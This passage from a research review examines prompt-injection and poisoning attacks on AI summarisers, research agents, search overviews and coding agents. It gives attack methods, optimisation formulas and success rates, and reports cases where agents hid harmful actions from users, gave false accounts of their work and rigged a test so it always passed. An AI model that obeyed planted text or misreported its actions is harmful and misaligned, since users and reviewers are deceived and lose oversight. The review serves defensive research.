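| Average SBERT similarity | 0.698 | 0.695 |

The table doesn't support Verma and Yadav's view that the low scores are evidence of substantial damage. Llama 4 Scout followed the hidden text almost twice as often as Gemma, yet the two models' similarity scores are nearly the same. Most of the difference between the paired summaries must have another cause, most likely that a model rarely words a summary the same way twice. Verma and Yadav give no scores for two summaries of the same clean page, which would have shown how large this ordinary variation is.

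Such measures can also miss the changes that matter most. If only the account number changes in a 40-word summary of an invoice, the two versions share 39 of 40 words in order, so their ROUGE-L score is 39/40, or 0.975. Two accurate summaries in different words could easily score 0.3. The manual judgements are therefore more useful, though they include changes of style that would benefit nobody. In the paper's example, a hidden instruction made the model describe a page of customer reviews in the voice of a pirate. This shows that hidden text reached the model and changed its output, but any reader would notice the change.

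In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) got an AI agent to produce a plausible but false summary. They built a website about European cities where visitors could post comments, and planted text on it saying that the visible content was only a temporary template for testing the layout. The text directed the reader to unrelated information about New York City. When asked to summarise the site, OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf, described New York instead.

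This attack relied on giving Operator a plausible reason to ignore the page, not on hidden code, because Operator worked from screenshots. Shapira and colleagues noticed that Operator was less likely to warn of a possible injection, or to ask the user for confirmation, when the planted text was phrased as a recommendation rather than an order. They give no rate for this observation and don't say how often the false summary worked. Their success rates of 80 to 100% are for a different agent and for other attacks, which stopped the agent working, sent it to another site, stole a file or posted on social media.

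### One review among a hundred

In each of these tests, the model summarised a single page or log entry, so the attacker's text made up much of what it read. A summary of many sources ought to be safer. If a shop's website summarises 100 customer reviews and one is malicious, an honest reader would give that review about 1% of the weight.

The order of the reviews can also weaken an attack. Many older attacks were designed for planted text that comes last, directly before the model answers. Among several reviews, the planted text may land anywhere, and the reviews after it weaken its effect. *ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025) presents an attack that works in any position and requires control of only one source.

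The attacker first chooses the answer the model should give. A program then searches for a text that makes this answer likely however the sources are arranged. In symbols, it looks for a planted text x that minimises

L(x) = E[ −log P(r | s, π(S, x)) ]

where r is the attacker's chosen answer, s the instruction to summarise, S a set of other reviews and π a random ordering of everything. P is the probability that the model gives answer r. E means the average over many choices of S and π, so a text scores well only if it works in most arrangements.

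The attacker doesn't know the real instruction or the other reviews, so another language model generates stand-ins for both. The program swaps pieces of the planted text, keeps the few best versions, and continues to score them against new sets of generated reviews so that no version is chosen because of one lucky arrangement. Finally, it tests the remaining versions on generated reviews it hasn't used before and picks the one that succeeds most often.

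Wang, Jia and Gong tried this on seven models whose parameters are public, six of them with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they tested a standard attack that combines several direct overrides.

| Task | Sources | Attacker's chosen answer | Standard attack | ObliInjection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise product reviews | 100 | The product is useless | 5.9% | 99.0% |
| Summarise news articles | 6 | The news is fake | 22.2% | 98.7% |
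| Answer a question from documents | 10 | The answer is unknown | 26.9% | 99.6% |

The search method seems to have mattered more than the averaging over different orders. When the researchers kept their search but scored each text in only one fixed order, success on product reviews was still 90.8%. When they kept the averaging and used an older search method, success fell to 28.0%.

An attacker could reuse the same text for many products. The researchers optimised each text on ten products and then tested it on the other 90, where it succeeded 97.1% of the time on average. For most of the models, the optimisation took less than four hours on one high-end graphics processor.

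Commercial models are harder to attack because their parameters are secret. A text optimised on five open models succeeded against GPT-4o 24.0% of the time. This rose to 95.2% when the attacker also used the next-token probabilities reported by OpenAI's API, which took about 120,000 queries. The same text then succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 87.3% of the time. Both models date from 2025 or earlier. A provider can make the attack harder by not disclosing probabilities.

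Wang, Jia and Gong also tested several defences on the product reviews. StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to follow only the developer's instruction, reduced the attack's success rate to 77.9% and 63.8%. Further training on examples of this attack lowered the rate to 53.3%, but it rose to 81.0% when the attacker changed the form of the planted text. Putting a label before each review had little effect, leaving the rate at 96.3%.

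Another defence removed one review at random, generated a summary, repeated this 50 times and took the majority result. The attack still succeeded 99.3% of the time. This is expected, because a random removal hits the one malicious review only about once in a hundred tries, so nearly every summary was still generated from a set that included it.

Detectors that examined each review separately did little better once the attacker adapted to them. One flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, as it often does to text produced by an automatic search. When the attacker put an ordinary review before the planted text, this detector missed 92.6% of the malicious reviews. A second detector, DataSentinel, missed 79.6%.

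These results show that one source can take over a summary completely, but the summaries in the main tests would have fooled few people. In 93.1% of the successful attacks on product reviews, the model output only the attacker's four-word verdict. In the rest, the output differed only in formatting. A shopper used to seeing a paragraph there would suspect a fault. A believable paragraph that shifted the balance of opinion would do more harm, but it is probably harder to force because the model would have to produce many more of the attacker's words.

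### False email summaries

Email gives an attacker an easier route, because the sender writes the whole message and the summariser may run without anyone asking it to. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a test at the security company Forcepoint that produced a false but believable summary. ClawBeat's *Hidden Prompts Trick AI Into False Email Summaries* (2026) condenses a Dark Reading story of 25 August 2026 that appears to be based on this research. The subject matches, and Gibney's test email contains dates from August and September 2026.

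Gibney built a Microsoft Outlook add-in that combined each email's headers and body into one text and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025. He prepared two invoice emails that looked almost the same on screen. One contained a hidden passage of white, zero-size text that made up 472 of the 1,009 characters the model received. The passage described the visible message as an outdated draft, gave different details as the true record, and included an instruction not to mention the draft or the notice itself.

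Gibney wrote down what would count as success before running the test, then had the model summarise each email ten times. All ten summaries of the clean email named the right contact person and the right deadline. All ten summaries of the altered email gave a false date and the false amount, which was more than five times the real one. None included the contact or the deadline, or mentioned the hidden notice. The only visible trace in the altered email was extra blank space above the sign-off.

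The omissions mattered as much as the false figures, because if the summary had also included the omitted details, the contradiction would have alerted the reader.

The attack's ten successes in ten runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to 0. At that setting the model gives much the same answer every time, so ten runs on one email are closer to one result than to ten. The system also had only a two-sentence instruction and no defences, which Gibney calls the most vulnerable way to build such a tool. ReversingLabs, another security company, reports him as saying that the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions, but his test can't establish that because it involved no product in real use.

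Other researchers have tested commercial products, where the attacks usually added text to the summary. IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) reports that one researcher hid a command in an email that made Google's Gemini put a false security alert in its summary of the message. The security company Permiso then got Microsoft's Copilot to reproduce a fake alert that looked like an official Microsoft notice.

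Permiso's researchers tested three versions of Copilot, two in Outlook and one in the workplace chat program Teams. According to Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026), they found Teams the most susceptible, but Copilot sometimes ignored the planted text and sometimes refused to follow it.

A fake alert may be more convincing in a summary than in the email, because many employees have learned to distrust messages from strangers but few have been trained to distrust their own software. eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* describes the attack as borrowing the assistant's voice and credibility. None of these reports measures how many people would believe the alert.

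A mail program could block Gibney's version by giving the model only the text that appears on the screen, but that wouldn't stop every false summary. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports that a forged email conversation misled a summariser without any hidden text.

Criminals have begun to try hiding injections in phishing emails. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers a campaign that the email security company Barracuda described on 7 October 2026. The email resembled internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment that led to malware or the theft of log-in details. Hidden text could make an AI assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent, which might prompt a recipient who had overlooked it to open it. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. Steve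 Wilson, who co-chairs an AI security project at the non-profit organisation OWASP, told ReversingLabs that he had seen attackers experimenting with such injections but no evidence of routine, large-scale use in email.

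## Fabricated reports

An agent's report can be false because the agent relied on sources an attacker wrote, or because the agent misdescribed its own work. For example, a market study may repeat invented test results from the web. A coding agent may report a harmless change but omit a harmful one it made in the same file. Checking the sources could expose the invented test results, but finding the omitted change requires reading the changed code.

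### How a planted page changes the next search

Research agents, such as the Deep Research products from OpenAI and Google, answer open-ended questions by working in a loop. Suppose a small firm asks one which accounting package to buy. The agent splits the question into smaller ones, such as price and security, searches the web for each, reads some of the results, and revises its plan based on what it finds. It may search tens or hundreds of times before it writes a long report with citations. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, point out that these agents mostly only read the web, so the main way they can do harm is through the report itself.

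The revised plan gives an attacker a second way to influence the report. If a planted page claims that one package loses records during tax audits, the agent may repeat the claim. It may also decide that audit failures deserve a search of their own, which may return more of the attacker's pages. In symbols, let X_t be the pages the agent has read after t rounds, and u the user's question:

q_(t+1) = Q(u, X_t)

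X_(t+1) = X_t ∪ R(q_(t+1))

Q is the planning step that produces the next query q, and R gives the pages the search returns. A planted page in X_1 can affect the report directly, but it can also change q_2 and therefore everything the agent reads afterwards.

Luo and colleagues' survey describes an attack called KidnapRAG that uses three pages. The first attracts the agent's initial search, the second changes its next query, and the third supplies the false evidence. The third page doesn't have to be relevant to the user's original question, because the agent will find it through the altered query.

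The definition of semantic corruption compares the agent's output with what an honest reader could write from the same material. That is harder to apply here because the attacker has helped choose the material, so an honest reader given the same pages might write much the same report. A better comparison is with a careful researcher who starts from the user's question and chooses their own searches.

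Older systems didn't have this weakness. In basic retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up a few passages once and the model answers from them. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) showed that a few planted passages could make such a system give an attacker's chosen answer to a chosen question. But *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the damage was limited to that answer, because a misleading passage didn't affect what the system looked up next.

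### Steering the plan with five articles

Pan and colleagues designed FORGE, an attack on the planning step. The attacker starts with a false story, for example that mainstream fusion research has failed and that sonofusion, which tries to fuse atoms using sound waves, has taken its place. A language model breaks the story into five claims, starting with one that most people would accept, and writes a short article for each. Each article argues plausibly for its claim and cites the earlier articles' conclusions as established findings. The agent then seems to have found several independent sources that agree.

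The researchers tested this on gpt-researcher, an open-source research agent, with three OpenAI models. The model o4-mini planned the research, GPT-4o mini searched and filtered, and GPT-4.1 wrote the report. They used 25 questions in five categories and planted five articles for each question. Software mixed these articles with real search results without putting them on the public web. It ranked everything by shared keywords and similarity of meaning, then kept only as many pages as the search had originally returned, so a planted article had to displace a real page.

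Pan and colleagues wanted to know how much of a report the attack had affected, so they created a score called PRISM. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, extracted 30 claims from each report and decided which of them matched claims in the planted articles. The score is

PRISM = (total weight of matching claims) / (total weight of all claims)

Factual claims have a weight of 4, recommendations 5, value judgements 6, claims about causes 7, and claims that frame the whole topic 8. A report with two sound factual claims and one planted framing claim would score 8/(4 + 4 + 8), or 50%. The researchers chose these weights themselves and didn't base them on tests with readers, but five other weighting schemes gave the same overall pattern. Human annotators agreed with the model's matching decisions on about 95% of 300 claims.

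With five planted articles, the average score was 26.4%, ranging from 14.2% for questions that compared methods to 35.1% for forecasts. Pan and colleagues think comparisons are harder to redirect because the report has to set the options side by side, whereas there is less firm evidence to contradict a false story in a forecast.

They also compared FORGE with older attacks and with simpler versions of itself on ten of the questions, where its score was higher than on the full set:

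| Attack | PRISM |
|---|---|
| AuthChain, which adds signs of authority to a passage | 18.8% |
| Five varied articles without arguments or links between them | 20.6% |
| PoisonedRAG | 23.0% |
| Five articles with arguments but no links | 27.9% |
| FORGE, with arguments and links | 38.5% |

The attack may have worked because it altered the plan or because the agent read more false pages. To separate these effects, the researchers saved the lists of sub-questions from runs with one planted article and from runs with five. They reused each list with either one or five planted articles available to the search.

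| | One article available | Five articles available |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions from a one-article run | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Sub-questions from a five-article run | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first list, four more false articles made no difference, because the agent's searches rarely led to them. The second list raised the score even when only one article was available. This is good evidence that the planted pages caused much of the harm by changing what the agent searched for. A filter that only checks each page as it arrives could miss that effect.

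More rounds of research didn't remove the false story. With three planted articles, the score stayed between 13 and 16% at every depth tested, but the falsehoods were harder to recognise in deeper runs. For a question about solar cells, the report from a shallow run contained a general claim that the field had abandoned perovskites, a leading class of new solar materials. The report from a deeper run contained an invented figure that reads like an ordinary research finding: perovskite modules had lost over 40% of their efficiency in eight months of desert sunlight.

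In the test, a single planted article made up 23.7% of the documents the agent retrieved on average, and five made up 52.3%. Few attackers could achieve such a large share on a popular topic. The simulation also left out the spam filters and site reputations that influence real search results, and Pan and colleagues consider their scores an upper bound for attacks through the web. Two other open-source agents kept fewer of the planted articles and had lower scores, 15.9% for DeerFlow and 7.5% for Perplexica.

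Pan and colleagues also tested a defence, root query anchoring, which repeats the user's original question to the model whenever it proposes new sub-questions. On the ten-question set, it reduced the score from 38.5% to 18.3%. Report quality, measured separately, rose from 0.50 to 0.62, probably because the agent went off topic less often. The defence doesn't remove false pages from the search results, and Pan and colleagues warn that an attacker could keep them there by matching the wording of the question more closely.

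### An invented standard of comparison

Root query anchoring helps when a planted page pulls the agent away from the user's question. It helps less when the planted idea looks like a sensible way to answer that question. Luo and colleagues tested such an attack, which they call agenda seeding. The attacker introduces a fictitious measure for comparing products, without writing any instructions.

An attacker might plant a page for the firm choosing an accounting package, describing an invented index of how well packages cope with an audit. An agent that accepted the index would look for each package's score and might find a good one only for the attacker's package. It could report each score accurately and still recommend the wrong product, because it judged the packages by a false standard.

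Luo and colleagues ran 3,520 research tasks in a sandbox rather than on the live web. Agenda seeding made the attacker's product the top recommendation in 16 to 28% of reports. With the same budget, ordinary prompt injections and text written to appeal to AI search systems had almost no effect. Injection detectors failed against agenda seeding because it contains no commands. Root query anchoring failed too, presumably because asking how products score on a relevant-sounding measure is a reasonable part of comparing them.

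Telling the agent to verify claims reduced the attack's success but made the reports less useful. Provenance tags, which record where each piece of text came from, preserved the reports' quality, but the attacker could get around them by spreading the measure over several websites so that it no longer seemed to depend on one source.

A commercial attacker would probably try something closer to agenda seeding than to FORGE, since a marketing department could invent such a measure without thinking of it as an attack. But neither experiment shows how well a commercial research product would resist these attacks. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, only 26.5% dealt with the planning stage, and none carried out a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial product.

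### Borrowing a page that agents already read

Both attacks work only if the agent reads the planted text, which can be hard to achieve with a new website. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies an easier method, in which an attacker adds a comment to a popular page, such as a Reddit thread, that search engines already return for many questions on the topic.

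Researchers asked three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software and local restaurants. Between 17 and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content. The agents often retrieved the same pages when the questions were reworded, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the exact wording of a user's question.

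To simulate the attack, software between the agent and the search engine added about 13 words to the snippet (the short extract shown under a search result) of one frequently retrieved page. The altered snippet reached the agent in 57 to 76% of runs, and in 38 to 51% of those runs the report mentioned the attacker's made-up product or service. The paper's abstract gives a similar range for all generated reports, but the detailed results show that it applies only to runs where the agent received the altered snippet. For Co-STORM, the snippet reached the agent in 60.6% of runs and the attack succeeded in 50.6% of those, so the overall success rate was 30.7%.

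In one run, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin and cited the Reddit page as its source. In a real attack, a reader who followed the citation would find a comment supporting the recommendation. Luo and colleagues call this citation laundering, because a planted claim gains credibility from appearing in a report full of genuine references. They also warn that a website could show the planted text only to AI agents, so a person checking the citation would see a clean page. None of the studies they reviewed had specifically examined this tactic.

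Some false recommendations were easier to plant than others. Across the three agents, a fake roadside assistance service appeared in 66.7 to 100% of reports once the agent had received the altered snippet, but a fake cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may be more sceptical of unfamiliar cryptocurrencies.

The attack didn't necessarily weaken with longer texts, such as those agents read when they open a page. When the agents received whole Reddit threads in which the planted text made up at most 4% of the words, they still mentioned the false entity in 30 to 53% of the runs where they received that text. All three agents used GPT-4o mini, so newer models may do better.

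The danger to commercial products probably depends on which sources they cite. Google's Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from sites with user-written content, while OpenAI's took only 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack either product, because that would have required putting false information on the live web.

### Changing which results a search overview cites

An AI search overview is the short answer that some search engines print above their results. In its simplest form, a search returns a list of pages, each with a title, an address and a snippet. A model picks the most relevant pages and writes an answer that cites them. The model may not run any further searches that a planted page could redirect, but an attacker can still try to influence which pages it picks.

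*Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (Smirnov, 2026) describes training a small language model to rewrite snippets so that an overview would cite them. The queries came from an Amazon shopping dataset, and the results came from a real search engine. For each query, GPT-4.1 nano chose three of 7 to 10 results. The rewriting model was rewarded when GPT-4.1 nano chose its snippet, and received a smaller reward for keeping the snippet close to its original length. Without the second reward, it learned to get its snippets chosen by making them longer than the others.

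Training failed when the rewriting model received only the snippet it had to improve. It succeeded when the model also received the competing snippets, and on 90 new queries the overview then cited the rewritten snippets more often than the originals. Smirnov concludes that a snippet needs to look better than the competing ones, and that no single style works best in every case.

Rewriting a snippet can produce false evidence. For a search about Starbucks gift cards, GPT-4.1 nano and its variants never chose Walmart's snippet in seven tests. A successful rewrite of that snippet promised delivery or in-store pick-up, neither of which the original had mentioned. The rewriting model had copied the promise from a competing Best Buy snippet, but an overview that repeated it would still have a citation for it.

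Titles and addresses limited what an altered snippet could achieve. When Smirnov put irrelevant or harmful text in a result's title and optimised only its snippet, the overview didn't cite the result. Training also failed against GPT-5 mini. To find out why, Smirnov shuffled the titles, addresses and snippets among the results and checked which changes affected the model's choices. GPT-5 mini's choices depended more on the address than on the snippet, whereas the snippet mattered most for GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini.

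A preference for known web addresses offers some protection, because an attacker with a new website can't use a famous shop's address. But it would do little against an attacker's comment on Reddit, whose address the model may already favour.

Smirnov planted a harmful claim in a competing snippet, promoting watch straps as a way to tie people up. The rewriting model copied the claim into the snippet it was improving, and the overview then cited that result. This was one successful example from a very limited test, so it doesn't give a success rate.

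The experiment is better evidence about how the model chooses sources than about false answers, because in most tests the simulated overview returned only the numbers of its three chosen results and wrote no answer. Smirnov treats consistent choices as a sign of bias. In 48 of 90 queries, the model chose the same result in all seven tests, which would happen in fewer than two queries if it chose at random. But a system that always picked the three most useful results would be just as consistent.

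### Agents that hide what they did

In these experiments, the agent repeated falsehoods from its sources. An injection can also make an agent lie about its own actions, which even a perfect check of the sources won't reveal. The best large-scale evidence comes from a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues organised, which produced 8,648 successful attacks.

In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then judged whether the agent's response met the scenario's criteria. These always included concealment, meaning that the response contained no sign of the manipulation. Some scenarios also required a false justification, such as describing a destructive command as routine maintenance. The model scored the response on each criterion from 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 7, and didn't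 see the planted text. Seven scenarios used only the action test, and two used only the response test.

In the inbox scenario, where planted text tells the assistant to hide a contract deadline, the program looked for the tool call that marked the message as read, and the language model checked whether the assistant's summary revealed the attack. An attack would count as failed if the assistant marked the message as read but told the user about the strange instruction. It would also count as failed if the assistant left the deadline out of its summary without marking the message as read, although that omission could do the same harm.

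The lie was more direct in another scenario, where a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review and an attacker had planted an instruction in an existing customer review. The successful attack made the assistant post a one-star review and tell the user that the five-star review was online.

The two tests show that doing harm and hiding it are partly separate problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the response test, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely carried out the action, and when it did, only 23.7% of cases passed the response test. That share was 37.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

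Many attacks included an instruction to keep quiet or the exact words to say to the user, so the agent was often following another instruction when it gave a false account. The figures above therefore don't show that the models decided to deceive anyone. Attempts that included a script succeeded 3.9% of the time, compared with 3.0% for attempts that included an instruction to keep quiet. The comparison is weak because many attempts used several techniques at once.

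Attacks succeeded in 2.51% of attempts against coding agents, compared with 3.13% for agents that operate a computer through its screen and 4.82% for agents that use other tools. In one successful attack, a user asked an agent to contribute to an open-source database driver. An attacker had planted a claim in the project's documentation that a test was unreliable. The agent changed the test so that it would always pass, even if someone later broke that part of the program, and told the user that this improved stability.

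Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding rate was lower because they built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, which may resemble the material developers use in safety training. If they are right, some of the higher rates for other agents may reflect less realistic scenarios.

These rates are an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because the test conditions favoured the attackers. Besides seeing the conversation in advance, participants could see which tools the agent had used, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger, including details such as a message's identifier. Real attackers would usually have to discover or guess these things. The organisers also asked companies to turn off the separate filters that some normally place around their models.

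But the rates are averages that include many failed attempts, so they don't cap the success rate of a skilled attacker who reuses a text that already works. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Success ranged from 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 selected attacks that had originally worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time against the other models. The competition also allowed the agent only one turn after it read the planted text, so it didn't test what an attacker could achieve over a longer exchange.

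### A delay missing from the pull request

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a coding agent hid a code change from its reviewers. Programmers usually propose changes to shared code in a pull request, which shows the altered lines and includes a summary of what changed and why. Coding agents can write both the code and the summary.

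The attack used AGENTS.md, a file that gives coding agents instructions about a project. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, treats this file as part of the trusted context, T, although other software may be able to write to it.

NVIDIA's security team wrote a small program that printed a greeting, along with a malicious library that the program depended on. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting from "Hello, World!" to "Hello OpenAI". When the build step ran the library, the library checked for a setting that identifies Codex's working environment. It behaved normally unless it found the setting, so a developer who tried the program elsewhere would have seen nothing wrong. When it did find the setting, it wrote its own AGENTS.md file into the project.

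The file contained instructions for Codex to make the program wait five minutes before doing anything, and to leave this delay out of the pull request's title and summary. They also directed Codex to ignore the developer's request but describe the pull request as if it had carried the request out. Codex added the delay, along with a code comment instructing AI summarisers not to mention it. The comment was a second injection, aimed at the model that wrote the summary, and the summary left out the delay.

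The altered program that NVIDIA published still contains the old greeting, so Codex skipped the requested change and made a different one. The planted instructions told it to report the opposite. A reviewer who trusted the summary would have had no reason to read the altered lines, where the delay and the suspicious comment were visible.

NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how the risk differed from that of any other malicious library and whether reviewers could see the changed lines. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI concluded on 19 August that the attack didn't significantly increase the existing risk and said it planned no changes.

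NVIDIA accepts that this assessment is fair, because the attacker's library could already run code in the project and could have delayed the program without Codex. However, the attack put the delay in the project's own code, where it would remain even if the developers removed the library. It also gave the reviewers a false account of the change, apparently from a tool they trusted.

NVIDIA's test was a single demonstration on a tiny program, so it doesn't show how often Codex would obey such a file. The five-minute delay was easy to notice because anyone who ran the program would have to wait for the greeting, but a security weakness introduced through the same file might cause no visible problem.

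## Backdoors and weaknesses in generated code

A coding agent's rules have to let it edit files. Software that checks each tool call against those rules can confirm that the agent changed a file in the right project. But it can't tell a safe edit from a dangerous one without predicting what the program will do when it runs, which is when any harm would occur.

Flawed code does harm when it runs, which may be months after the agent wrote it, on a server full of customer records that the agent never had access to. The program then has the server's permissions, which may be much wider than the agent's. It can let an intruder in even if nobody is misled, whereas a poisoned summary does damage only if it misleads a reader.

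An attacker can aim for a backdoor or a weakness. A backdoor is hidden access that someone builds in deliberately, such as a login page that accepts an extra password known only to the attacker. A weakness is the kind of flaw that honest programmers also produce, such as a disabled certificate check. When a program connects to a bank's server, it normally checks a digital certificate to confirm that the server belongs to the bank. Programmers sometimes turn this check off while testing. If it stays off, anyone who controls the network in between can pose as the bank and read the traffic.

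A backdoor is useful only to the attacker, but it is hard to pass off as a mistake once found. Anyone who discovers a weakness can exploit it, and the attacker still has to find out where the program is running, but a weakness looks like an accident. Language models also produce such flaws when nobody is attacking them, so reviewers can rarely tell from the finished code whether there was an attack.

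### One changed line

This Python function builds the part of a web page that greets a visitor by name:

```python
from html import escape

def greeting(name):
    return "<p>Hello, " + escape(name) + "</p>"
```

HTML, the language of web pages, uses angle brackets to mark formatting and other commands. The call to `escape` replaces such characters with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text. Suppose an agent writes the last line without it:

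```python
    return "<p>Hello, " + name + "</p>"
```

A programmer might check the function with a simple test:

```python
assert greeting("Ana") == "<p>Hello, Ana</p>"
```

Both versions pass, because "Ana" contains nothing to escape. They differ if a visitor enters `<b>Ana</b>` as a name. The first version displays those characters as typed, and the second displays Ana in bold. Bold type is harmless, but it means the browser treats the visitor's text as part of the page. Another visitor could enter a program instead of a name, and if the site shows names to other people, that program would run in their browsers. Programmers call this weakness cross-site scripting.

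More tests of the same kind wouldn't help. Let f be the safe function, g the altered one and S the set of inputs in the tests. The altered function passes if

g(s) = f(s) for every s in S

and it is still dangerous if g(z) ≠ f(z) for some input z that an attacker can send. A test with `<b>Ana</b>` would expose the difference, but only a programmer who already had this weakness in mind would write one. An agent can also weaken the test itself, as one did in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues organised.

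### Insecure code without an attacker

Models often leave out such protections without being told to. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Pearce and colleagues, who found weaknesses in about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, wrote for security-relevant tasks. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) quotes a study in which 62.07% of model-generated C programs were vulnerable. These figures describe older models and shouldn't be applied to current ones, but they show that a high rate of insecure code isn't in itself evidence of an attack.

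The attacker's effect is the difference between two rates for the same tasks. In the notation used for semantic corruption, where u is the user's task, T the trusted context, X the untrusted content and M the planted text, it is

E = P(w | u, T, X with M) − P(w | u, T, X without M)

where w means that the generated code contains the weakness. If a model writes vulnerable code in 70% of attacked cases and 60% of clean ones, the attack accounts for 10 percentage points.

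The second rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. It is easier to introduce a security flaw into a function that opens a file named by a visitor than into one that adds up a column of numbers. If the attacked programs opened files and the clean ones only added numbers, almost any attack would look powerful.

### Comments in the source code

Programmers leave comments in their code, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program. But a coding assistant reads them along with the rest of the file it is working on. Some of that text may come from a stranger, such as in a snippet from a forum or a file from a shared library.

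Munir and colleagues measured how models respond to a comment that describes an insecure feature. They tested ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5 and IBM's Granite. Each model completed 700 unfinished pieces of Python website code, each with a to-do comment describing the missing part. The comments covered ten types of weakness, including cross-site scripting, SQL injection, command injection (the server runs a visitor's text as a system command) and path traversal (a visitor can open files outside the permitted folder). For comparison, the models also completed 700 ordinary Python tasks.

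Five automatic detectors examined the results, and a program counted as vulnerable if any detector found a flaw of medium severity or higher. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of the programs with an insecure comment were vulnerable, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% of the ordinary ones. Among the vulnerable programs, 86.2% to 91.0% had a flaw rated high or critical.

Neither size nor training clearly explained how often a model produced vulnerable code. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, did so 77.6% of the time, and one with 3 billion had the highest rate. In three pairs of models that differed only in their later training, the version trained to follow instructions had a rate 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points lower. Munir and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is already present before that training.

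One detector looked for fixed patterns, which might have matched the requested flaws too closely. Without that detector, the rate was about 62 to 79% for eight of the models and 46 to 54% for the other two.

The gap of 74 to 88 points between attacked and ordinary programs is far too high an estimate of the attacker's effect. Every attacked program passed a visitor's input to a sensitive operation, but few of the ordinary tasks did. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the gap therefore reflects both the comment and the type of task. A fair comparison would have used the same 700 unfinished programs with a harmless comment in place of the insecure one.

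Another doubt is that the standing instruction told the model to complete every part marked with a to-do comment, and the comment was the only description of what to write. In a real attack, the model would also have the developer's own request to follow. The printed example calls for code that runs whatever system command a visitor names, which would be difficult to write safely. The experiment is good evidence that small models will build an insecure feature when a comment describes one, but not of how often a planted comment could divert a model from the developer's request.

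The standing instruction also told the model to remove the to-do comments from its answer. A tool that worked this way would delete the attacker's text from the finished code but leave the flaw in place.

Munir and colleagues report one informal test of a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from July 2026. The model refused a direct request for code that would let a visitor's input set administrator rights, but wrote the code when the same goal appeared as a to-do comment in an unfinished program. One example can't establish a pattern, but a model's training to refuse dangerous requests in conversation may not carry over to completing a file.

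### Poisoned examples in a code library

Some coding tools search a library of existing code for examples that resemble the developer's request, then give the best matches to the model. Companies often build these libraries from public repositories and datasets. Gadey and colleagues studied an attacker who contributes to such a public source and hopes a company will copy it. The attacker can't see or query the company's system.

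The attacker first picks a task that developers are likely to request and finds sound code that performs it. One of Gadey and colleagues' examples is a function for downloading a log file. The original passes the requested file name through a check that keeps it inside the log folder. The altered version replaces this check with `trim`, which only removes spaces from the ends of the name. The altered function still downloads log files correctly, but it will also open files elsewhere on the server. In a second example, written in C, the attacker replaces `snprintf` with `sprintf`, which has no length limit and can write past the end of the memory set aside for a message.

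The attacker then adds a false comment. In one case, a function displays a user's name as a small badge in search results. According to its documentation, all output is properly escaped to prevent injection, but the code below puts the name into the page without escaping it. The comment is data injection and contains no command. It is intended to make the model treat the function as a secure example and copy it with less scrutiny.

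Gadey and colleagues made 85 such examples, 65 in Java and 20 in C, covering ten types of weakness. They mixed them with 12,053 sound examples, so 0.7% of the library was poisoned. They submitted 85 requests, one for each poisoned example. An attack succeeded if the poisoned example was among the three that the search gave to the model and the generated code contained the attacker's chosen weakness. A separate model, GLM-5.1, judged whether the code contained that weakness.

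The search picked the poisoned example every time. The attack succeeded in 79 of 85 cases (93%) with Code Llama 13B, and in 68 (80%) with both Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. Gadey and colleagues also separated the effect of the altered code from that of the false comment, using Code Llama:

| Examples added to the library | Generated programs with the chosen weakness |
|---|---|
| Sound versions of the same 85 functions | 25 of 85 |
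| Altered code without the false comment | 77 of 85 |
| Altered code with the false comment | 79 of 85 |

This is a much better comparison than the one for planted comments, because the requests were the same and the added examples differed only in their flaws and comments. The full attack accounts for the flaws in 54 of the 85 programs, or 64 percentage points. Code Llama would probably have produced the other 25 flawed programs even with a safe example.

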